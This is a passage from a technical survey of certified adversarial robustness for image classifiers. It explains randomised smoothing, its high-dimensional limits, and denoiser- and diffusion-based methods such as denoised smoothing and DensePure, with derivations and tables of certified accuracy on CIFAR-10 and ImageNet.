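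Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for all noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, under mild conditions. Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values. If the attacker adds r to each of d values, the sum rises by r·d. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ·√d, because independent errors partly cancel. Measured against the noise, the attack has a size of

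r·d / (σ·√d) = r·√d / σ

so the r needed to flip the label shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A certificate has to hold for every possible classifier, including this one. Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps, since the sum of many independent values is almost Gaussian anyway. With uniform noise between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is always less than 2b/d, which shrinks even faster.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if smoothing is to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, in at least 99% of those values. This holds even if the noise is not independent between pixels. The guarantee requires that an attack barely change the distribution of noisy images, because otherwise some classifier could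 tell the two distributions apart and change its answer. For large enough images, the noise would overwhelm the picture. Blum and colleagues concluded that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost the best available method.

Yang and colleagues also allowed the noise distribution to depend on the image. They proved that even then, a scheme that relies only on how often each label occurs under the noise cannot certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much larger than order 1/√d. Gaussian noise reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

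A method that collects more information about the classifier could avoid the limit. Yang and colleagues mention one that is about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double-sampling randomised smoothing as another possible solution, which also needs extra computation.

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise, which would ease the limits on ℓ2 radii but not on ℓ∞ radii. If an image has twice the resolution in each direction, averaging each block of four pixels restores the original size and halves the noise. The system can then use twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

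*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that ℓ2 certificates also shrink as images get larger. It cites an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that radius grows roughly as σ·√d, so the bound stays near 5σ. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise does not grow with the image.

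### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noisy copies

The smoothing theorem holds for every classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier recognises most noisy copies of the image. Networks trained on clean photographs usually don't. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves each pixel value by about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255. With pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, the total change has a length of about 14, and almost no noisy copy lies much closer to the original than that. The copies therefore look quite different from the images an ordinary network has learned to classify.

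In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing directly to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and measured a standard accuracy of about 10%, the level of random guessing. An ordinary ImageNet network smoothed the same way had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5.

Lecuyer and colleagues dealt with this by adding noise to the training images, as did Cohen and colleagues, who found that certified accuracy was lower when the amount of noise in training differed from the amount used at prediction time. Too little noise in training seemed worse than too much. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), later methods got better results by also training on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. All of these methods require a specially trained classifier, often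 a separate one for each noise level.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser D instead. Their smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label that f( D(x + σ·z) ) is most likely to return

The system adds noise, removes it, classifies the result and takes a vote over many repetitions. The denoiser D followed by the classifier f is itself a classifier, so the theorem and the certification procedure apply without change.

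The procedure resembles DiffPure with a majority vote, but the denoiser has an easier task because it only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength. The theorem, rather than the denoiser, protects against the attack, even one that exploits weaknesses in the denoiser. Salman and colleagues write that they "transform the problem of adversarial defense to the problem of Gaussian denoising".

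They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using existing network designs called DnCNN and MemNet, and compared two training objectives. The usual one for denoisers is the mean squared error,

average of ‖ D(x + σ·z) − x ‖²

which rewards restoring the original pixel values. It needs neither labels nor a classifier. The stability objective instead rewards keeping the classifier's answer:

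average of ℓ( F(D(x + σ·z)), f(x) )

Here F gives the classifier's probability for each label, f(x) is the label the classifier gives the clean image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when F assigns that label a high probability. Training changes only the denoiser. The stability objective uses the classifier's own labels, but using the true labels gave similar results.

On CIFAR-10, training with the stability objective alone usually gave the best certificates. This required too much computation on ImageNet, so the group first trained with the squared error and then fine-tuned with the stability objective. The first stage took about nine hours on four data-centre graphics cards, and the second took another 36 to 42 hours.

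The fine-tuned denoisers produced higher certified accuracy but worse-looking pictures. In one example, a denoised picture of an elephant had strange artefacts that did not appear when the denoiser was trained with squared error alone.

### Defending a classifier with or without access to it

Salman and colleagues distinguish two settings by the defender's access to the classifier. In the white-box setting, the defender has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients through it to train the denoiser. In the black-box setting, the defender can only submit images and read the answers, for example as a customer of an online service. In other work on adversarial examples, these terms usually describe the attacker's access.

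The stability objective requires the classifier's gradients, so in the black-box setting the group trained the denoiser on surrogates, other classifiers they had full access to. On CIFAR-10, training with the stability objective alone worked best with 14 surrogates, but one was enough when the denoiser had first been trained with squared error. On ImageNet, a denoiser fine-tuned with a smaller network also helped a larger one not used in its training.

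The table shows certified accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Each figure is for the best noise level at that radius. "Retrained" is the method of Cohen and colleagues, which Salman and colleagues regarded as an upper limit for their own.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Retrained | Ordinary, no denoiser | Denoiser, black-box | Denoiser, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 62% | 32% | 48% | 50% |
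| ImageNet, 0.5 | 52% | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 39% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 29% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 59% | 7% | 45% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45% | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 21% | 0% | 13% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 13% | 0% | 10% | 13% |

Adding a denoiser made a large difference everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the white-box version came within four points of the retrained classifier at every radius, without changing the original classifier. The black-box version was up to 25 points behind.

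On ImageNet, even the white-box version was 12 to 25 points behind. It also lost more standard accuracy at high noise levels, with 38% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 62% for the retrained classifier. The group certified its denoisers with 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest possible radius to about 3.2σ. More copies would have improved the results somewhat, but the smaller number cannot explain a 19-point gap at a radius of 0.5, where the limit matters less.

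### Tests on commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues also defended four commercial services whose networks are secret: Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. They added noise to each picture and denoised it before sending it to the service. They took the label with the highest confidence score as the service's answer.

The experiment used 100 random ImageNet pictures and noise with σ = 0.25. Both types of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the online classifiers directly. The fine-tuned denoisers were generally better, although they had been trained using only public surrogate models. This was the first demonstration that a customer could add a robustness guarantee to an online classifier without the provider's help.

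The guarantee was small, however. To limit the cost, the group sent only 100 noisy copies of each picture. At an error rate of 0.1%, even unanimous agreement among 100 copies certifies a radius of at most 1.5σ, or 0.38. On a 224-by-224 picture, this is an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.25/255. Sending 1,000 copies to the Azure service improved the certificates, but a customer would have to pay for ten times as many queries.

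Salman and colleagues chose two common denoisers and expected better ones to narrow the gap to retrained classifiers. Later systems used diffusion models as denoisers. Hedayatnia and colleagues credit these models with the best results among denoisers placed in front of existing classifiers.

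## Certified robustness from off-the-shelf diffusion models

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined public diffusion models with public classifiers and trained nothing for their main results. On ImageNet, they achieved a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier method. They write that the approach needs "no new technical ideas", and it takes fewer than 15 lines of code apart from the two networks.

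Kyungmin Lee had tried the same combination in 2021 but reached a certified accuracy of only 41% at this radius. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were not good enough.

### Matching the noise level to a timestep

Randomised smoothing adds noise to an image at full strength, giving x + σ·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Diffusion models work with a fainter image, √α·x + √(1−α)·ε. Multiplying the smoothed copy by √α gives

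√α · (x + σ·ε) = √α·x + √α·σ·ε

The image part now agrees with the diffusion formula. The noise part agrees too if √α·σ = √(1−α). Squaring both sides and dividing by α gives

σ² = (1 − α) / α, or equivalently α = 1 / (1 + σ²)

Since α falls steadily over the diffusion steps, each σ has one best-matching step.

The pixel scale needs care. Certified radii and σ refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, but the diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise. For σ = 0.5, the model therefore receives noise of 1.0, and

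α = 1 / (1 + 1²) = 0.5

Both the image and the noise are then multiplied by √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Putting 0.5 into the formula directly would give α = 0.8, which is the setting for half as much noise. On the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the three usual noise levels correspond to these steps:

| σ, pixel values from 0 to 1 | σ on the model's scale | α | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 145 |
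| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 259 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 396 |

By the same conversion, DiffPure's noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on ImageNet.

### The algorithm

The system processes each noisy copy in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Convert the result to the model's scale and multiply it by √α, giving x_t.
3. Run the diffusion network once, at the matching timestep, to get its noise estimate ε̂, and compute the clean image as x̂ = ( x_t − √(1−α)·ε̂ ) / √α.
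4. Classify x̂ with the ordinary classifier.

It repeats this with fresh noise and returns the most common label. The certificate comes from the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that the noise raises a pixel value from 0.6 to 0.9. The true ε for this pixel is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On the model's scale 0.9 becomes 0.8, and multiplying by 0.707 gives 0.566. If the network estimates ε̂ = 0.5, step 3 gives

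( 0.566 − 0.707 · 0.5 ) / 0.707 ≈ 0.30

which is a pixel value of 0.65. The estimate removes most of the added 0.3 but misses the original value by 0.05.

Carlini and colleagues stop at the first estimate, so each copy needs only one run of the diffusion network. An image generator would continue through all the lower noise levels.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the group used a diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol with 552 million parameters and the BEiT-large classifier, which has 305 million parameters and a standard accuracy of 88.6%. They certified 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last row of the table gives the best result of any earlier method at each radius.

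| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier method | – | 57.0% | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The earlier methods in the last row all trained their classifiers specially for noisy images. Among methods that put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, the best earlier result at radius 0.5 was Lee's 41%, so the improvement over those methods was 30 percentage points.

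Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison an ensemble of specially trained classifiers does slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0 the diffusion denoiser is about ten points behind. They attribute this to a diffusion model's tendency to "hallucinate" on very noisy images, producing signs of a class the original did not belong to.

### Why one denoising step beat many

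Running all the remaining diffusion steps produces sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues argue that it makes the classifier's task harder. At the first step, the denoiser's input already contains all the available information about the original image. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The denoiser then fills the gap with invented detail, and so in effect makes part of the classification decision.

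A single estimate avoids settling on one possible clean image because training with squared error favours the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one. If the noisy picture could show either of two dog breeds, the estimate is a blur between them, whereas the full process produces a detailed image of one breed.

The group's direct evidence is mainly example images at σ = 1.0. One denoising step gave blurry but mostly faithful images. The full process gave more realistic images, but these often showed something other than the original subject, and the classifier labelled them as what they showed.

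Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) later reported ImageNet results in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. With the same classifier, one-step denoising had a certified accuracy of 61.0% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for DensePure, a multi-step method, when DensePure used only one denoised version per noisy copy. One-step denoising also had higher certified accuracy at every larger radius, although standard accuracy was almost the same.

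The number of steps apparently isn't the problem in itself. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise during denoising. It takes 18 steps and runs the network 35 times per copy. The table shows how often two CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled the denoised images correctly.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
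| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic, 18 steps | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT | Deterministic, 18 steps | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The deterministic sampler did better in every case, by 18 points for the weaker classifier at the highest noise level. This supports the view that the fresh noise hurts performance. One step remained the practical choice because certification has to repeat every extra network run for each noisy copy.

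Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, found another way to use many denoising steps. They guide the denoising with the input image and treat each guided step as a differentially private mechanism. They then add up the privacy losses to certify the whole process. With one guidance strategy, the method improved both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet.

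### How much of the gain came from the denoiser

The diffusion model, the classifier and the classifier's training data were all better than in the work of Salman and colleagues. Several experiments help separate their effects.

One concerns how the denoiser learns. Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, whereas diffusion models learn all levels together. Carlini and colleagues trained seven CIFAR-10 diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured the accuracy of the same ViT classifier on the denoised images:

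| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training on the full range of noise levels worked better than training on a single level, even when the test used only that level. At σ = 0.5, the gain was 12 points with everything else unchanged.

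The next table compares complete systems by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues used Nichol and Dhariwal's 50-million-parameter diffusion model and certified the whole test set with 100,000 noisy copies per image. Their ViT classifier was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and then trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-110 result with a diffusion model comes from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested 500 images with 10,000 copies each. "Fine-tuned" means that the classifier was trained further on denoised images.

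| Denoiser | Classifier | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, white-box | ResNet-110 | No | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | No | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model | ViT | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
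| Diffusion model | ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| None (best earlier results) | Specially trained | No | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 22 points higher with the unmodified ViT than in the first row. The new denoiser accounts for about four of these points, the stronger Wide-ResNet for about ten, and the ViT with its extra data for the remaining seven. The experiments do not separate the effect of the ViT's design from that of its extra data.

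The four-point gap probably understates the value of the diffusion model, because Salman and colleagues had tuned their white-box denoiser to the particular classifier. Their black-box version, with the same type of network, was about 25 points below the diffusion model at this radius.

Extra data was not essential either. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet did slightly better than the unmodified ViT at a radius of 0.5 and beat the best earlier result without extra data. Specially trained classifiers still did better at radii of 0.75 and 1.0.

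On ImageNet, much of the headline result comes from the strength of the classifier. When Lei and colleagues replaced BEiT-large with a smaller classifier of 81.35% standard accuracy, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 71.1% to 61.0%. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measured 61.4% with another smaller classifier. With either classifier, the lead over the best earlier method shrinks from 14 points to about four. But the main attraction of the approach is that it can use whatever classifier is currently best without retraining it.

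### The mismatch between denoised and natural images

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from the photographs on which the classifier trained. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this difference covariate shift and derive it from the one-step formula. Substituting x_t = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε into step 3 of the algorithm gives

x̂ = x + √( (1−α)/α ) · (ε − ε̂)

The square root equals σ on the model's scale, so any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by this noise level in the denoised image. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between denoised and original images grew steadily with σ, both in pixel values and in a measure of perceived similarity.

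Retraining the diffusion model to make it more accurate would take a lot of computation, so Hedayatnia and colleagues adapt the classifier instead. For each training image, they draw random noise and adjust it by a gradient step so that the denoised image becomes harder to classify. They then train the classifier on the denoised image. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% with fine-tuning on ordinary random noise and 74% with their method. At a radius of 1.5, the figures were 40%, 49% and 56%. They certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points.

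Denoising can turn a cat into a convincing dog, and training the classifier to label that image a cat would teach it a false association. To address this, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, make several denoised versions of each training image and keep those that the classifier already labels correctly. If there are none, they keep the version with the highest score for the correct label. If the classifier labels every version correctly, they also train it on adversarially altered versions.

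On ImageNet, the method changes only about 1% of the classifier's weights. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.9%, about the same as Carlini and colleagues achieved with a classifier more than three times as large. At a radius of 2.0, it rose from 29.5% to 39.4%. The selection matters most for the adversarial part. When that part was not restricted to selected images, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

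One group looks for difficult denoised images, and the other discards those that no longer seem to show their original class. Both methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a single gradient step from random noise usually leaves the object recognisable.

### Combining several noise levels

Tables of certified accuracy usually report the accuracy at the best noise level, σ, for each radius. Jeong and Shin object that no single classifier achieves all these figures, because nobody knows in advance which σ suits a given image. A system with σ = 1.0 can certify large radii but misclassifies many images that would be easy to classify with less noise.

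Their multi-scale smoothing tries the noise levels from highest to lowest. If one label clearly gets more than half the votes, the system returns it. Otherwise it moves to the next level, and it abstains if no level gives a clear majority. The same diffusion model works for every level because it can denoise at any σ.

The certificate has to cover the noise levels that returned no label, because an attack might make one of them return a wrong one. Suppose σ = 0.5 gives no majority and σ = 0.25 then returns "dog" with at least 99% of the votes. The usual formula certifies a radius of 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.58 for the second level. If "wolf" had at most 30% of the votes at the first level, an attack needs a length of at least 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 0.26 to give "wolf" a majority at that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.26.

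Jeong and Shin tested this on ImageNet. For the last row, they also fine-tuned the diffusion model to make it less likely to turn different noisy copies of an image into the same wrong class.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Three levels combined | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 14.6% |
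| Three levels, fine-tuned diffusion model | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 14.1% |

The combination more than doubled the standard accuracy of the noisiest system and kept its large certified radii. But at a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was still 19 percentage points below that of σ = 0.25 alone, partly because noisy levels sometimes produce a clear majority for a wrong answer, and the system then stops before reaching the more accurate ones. On CIFAR-10, these confident errors affected 14.5% of images in the combined system, compared with 7.6% at σ = 1.0 alone.

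Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that always preferring the largest usable σ often gives a smaller radius than a moderate one. They train a second network to predict the best σ for each image and apply smoothing to that prediction as well. The chosen σ and the label each have a radius within which they stay the same, and the label is safe within the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier adaptive methods by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 15.7% at 1.0. The extra network adds about 60% to the computation.

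### The cost on other vision tasks

A blurry picture may be enough to recognise a dog but not to trace its outline. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-step denoising in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on four tasks. They used step 10 of the diffusion model as low noise and step 396 as high noise, which correspond to a σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The table gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2 on unattacked images.

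| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.89% | 95.54% | 80.60% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 79.26% | 79.03% | 61.30% |
| Finding pictures of the same building, average precision | 84.46% | 83.82% | 62.03% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

High noise did more harm to the three tasks that depend on detail. Larger versions of DINOv2 also had this problem, and the largest one's depth error rose by 57%. In one example, denoising removed a boat from the picture, leaving the segmentation map empty. DINOv2 had not been fine-tuned on denoised images. Doing so might recover part of the loss, as it does in classification.

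Low noise barely reduced accuracy on clean images but gave little protection. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, a PGD attack that ignored the denoiser reduced classification accuracy to 46.3%, and an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step reduced it to 2.2%.

With high noise, the defense withstood every attack tried, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Each attack step used a single noise draw, and attacks that included high-noise denoising at every step failed even against the undefended network, probably because their gradients were too noisy to be useful. The experiments also denoised each image only once, without a vote over several noisy copies, so they provided no certificate of robustness.

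### The best certified figures and the computing time

The table lists certified accuracy on ImageNet for four systems derived from this approach, using the best noise level for each radius. Lei and colleagues replaced the denoiser and classifier with a single network that learns similar internal representations for noisier and cleaner versions of an image. The network labels noisy copies directly, without producing a denoised image.

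| System | Training of the classifier | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | None | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | Fine-tuning of 1% of the weights | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues | New network | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

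Of the improved results, those of Jang and colleagues are the most reliable because their test was larger. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with higher figures for DensePure, 67.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0. DensePure votes over several denoised versions of each noisy copy.

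On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies with smoothing are 80.3% at a radius of 0.25, by Jang and colleagues, and 46.6% at 1.0, by Hedayatnia and colleagues. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 84.5% at 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5 without smoothing. But their guarantee is weaker, because it depends on an estimate of how much small changes to the input can alter the network's output. If the estimate is too low, the stated radius is too large.

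Certification with a diffusion model takes minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, the system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000 copies with their smaller classifier. Ordinary smoothing took 1 minute 20 seconds for 100,000 copies, so the diffusion system was about 29 times slower per copy. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image for the diffusion system and 3.0 minutes for ordinary smoothing.

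The smaller version of Lei and colleagues' own network needs 6 seconds for 10,000 copies. The larger version, whose results are in the table, needs 1 minute 41 seconds for 100,000. A prediction without a certificate takes much less time. At the speed Lei and colleagues measured, the diffusion system would process 100 copies of an ImageNet picture in a little over two seconds.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a classifier with a deterministic guarantee, names two basic limits of smoothing. One is the computing time, and the other is the roughly 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, which the paper calls unacceptable in security-critical uses. It adds that a lower error rate would require far more noisy copies. For images on which all copies receive the same label, however, reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% at the same radius takes only a third more copies, by the formula for unanimous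 votes.

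## DensePure: many denoised versions and a vote

A single full run of a diffusion model may turn a noisy picture into the wrong object. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the full run 40 times for each noisy copy and took the most common label. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points over one-step denoising, but it needed 400 times as many evaluations of the diffusion network.

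### Reverse diffusion as sampling

Suppose the reverse process starts from an attacked image x_a, multiplied by √α to match the chosen diffusion step. The first theorem of Xiao and colleagues gives the probability density of ending at a clean image x:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²) ), with σ² = (1 − α)/α

Here p(x) is the density of natural images. The first factor favours images that are probable in general, and the second favours images close to the input. An image with p(x) = 0 cannot be the output, however close it is to the input.

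The formula follows from Bayes' rule. p(x) is the prior probability of x, and the exponential would give the likelihood of the noise if Gaussian noise had turned x into x_a. An exact reverse process has the same joint distribution of clean and noisy images as the noising process, so their conditional probabilities also match. The formula holds for any starting point. DensePure starts from a noisy copy of the image, which replaces x_a in the formula.

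Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *DiffSmooth* that one-step denoising approximates the mean of this distribution. A full run with random steps draws one sample from it, and a vote over many samples estimates which label has the highest total probability. If the diffusion model were exact and the classifier made no mistakes on clean images, that label would be the best possible guess from the noisy picture.

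### An example with two candidate images

Suppose that only two clean images are possible, a dog and a cat, at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from each other. An attacker starts with the dog and moves it a distance a straight towards the cat. The odds that one run returns the dog are

( p(dog) / p(cat) ) · exp( ( (2 − a)² − a² ) / (2σ²) )

For a = 0.5 and σ = 1, the exponent is (2.25 − 0.25)/2 = 1. If both images are equally probable beforehand, the odds are 2.72 to 1, so the dog comes out 73% of the time. It remains the more likely result as long as

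a < 1 + (σ²/2) · log( p(dog) / p(cat) )

| Prior probability of the dog, relative to the cat | σ | Chance of the dog at a = 0.5 | Attack length at which the cat overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Twice as high | 1 | 84% | 1.35 |
| A quarter | 1 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 98% | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 93% | 0.83 |

With equal priors, the result switches from one image to the other halfway between them. More noise gives the prior more weight and closeness less, which makes unusual pictures easier to attack. At σ = 1, an attack of length 0.31 is enough to turn the rarer dog into the cat.

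If each run has a 73% chance of returning the dog, the chance that most of the 40 runs in a vote return it is more than 99.8%, but if each run has only a 40% chance, it is below 10%.

### The robust region as a union of convex sets

The second theorem describes which attacked images the purifier would handle correctly. It uses a simplified purifier that always returns the most probable image under q instead of a random sample. Take a clean image x₀ with the true label and an image x₁ with a different label. The density q is higher at x₀ than at x₁ if

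(x_a − x₀) · (x₁ − x₀) < σ² · log( p(x₀) / p(x₁) ) + ‖x₁ − x₀‖² / 2

This extends the condition from the example to attacks in any direction. For a given x₁, it divides the space of images along a flat boundary. The attacked image has to meet the condition for every x₁ with a wrong label, and the points that do form a convex set. This set normally surrounds x₀, but if x₀ is improbable enough, the set may not contain it.

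The purifier can return any image with the true label, not only x₀. The robust region is therefore the union of the convex sets belonging to all images with that label. An attack that pushes an image out of one dog picture's set may push it into another's. Xiao and colleagues argue that this region could be much larger than the area around a single image that earlier guarantees considered. It tends to be large when images of the class are probable and far from images of other classes.

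The theorem does not provide a certificate that can be computed in practice. Computing one would require knowing p(x) for every image, and finding the largest ball inside the union is typically NP-hard because the union is generally not convex. In addition, the algorithm uses the majority label of its samples, which may differ from the label of the most probable image.

Both theorems assume that the reverse process uses the exact score. A third theorem covers a learned score that changes smoothly with the image. It equates the gap between the exact and learned distributions, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the score network's training loss. The proof treats this loss, an average over ordinary noisy images, as equal to an average over runs that start from one attacked image. The two averages can differ, so a network with a low loss could still be inaccurate on that image. Kassis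 and colleagues similarly object that the density formula fails when an attack makes the score network itself inaccurate.

These gaps do not affect DensePure's certificates, which come from randomised smoothing.

### The algorithm and its two votes

DensePure matches the noise level to a diffusion step in the same way as Carlini and colleagues. It then classifies each noisy copy as follows:

1. Run the reverse process K times from that step, with new random numbers each time.
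2. Classify the K denoised images.
3. Return the most common of the K labels.

The standard setting is K = 40. Each run takes b = 10 evenly spaced steps instead of all of them, so a run that starts at step 259 moves down about 26 steps at a time. With b = 1, every run would return the same one-step estimate, so voting would have no effect.

Smoothing then counts one label per noisy copy. The inner vote, across denoising runs from the same noisy copy, removes most of the denoiser's randomness but provides no guarantee. The certificate comes from the outer vote, across noisy copies.

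The inner vote can still increase the radius a lot. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that a single run gives the correct label with a probability of 70% for nine tenths of the noisy copies and 30% for the rest. Without an inner vote, the correct label gets

0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 66%

of the outer votes, and the radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.66) ≈ 0.21. With 40 runs per copy, the inner majority is almost always right for the first group and almost always wrong for the second. The correct label now gets about 90% of the outer votes, and the radius triples to about 0.63. Adding more noisy copies instead would only measure the 66% more precisely.

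If most noisy copies favour a wrong label, the inner vote makes the result worse. Shpilevskiy and colleagues found both effects on ImageNet, where using five inner votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered standard accuracy, for example from 58.0% to 55.2% at one noise level.

One certificate requires this many network runs:

| System | Noisy copies | Diffusion network | Classifier |
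|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step denoising | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 100,000 | 40 million | 4 million |
| ImageNet, one-step denoising | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, DensePure | 10,000 | 4 million | 400,000 |

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

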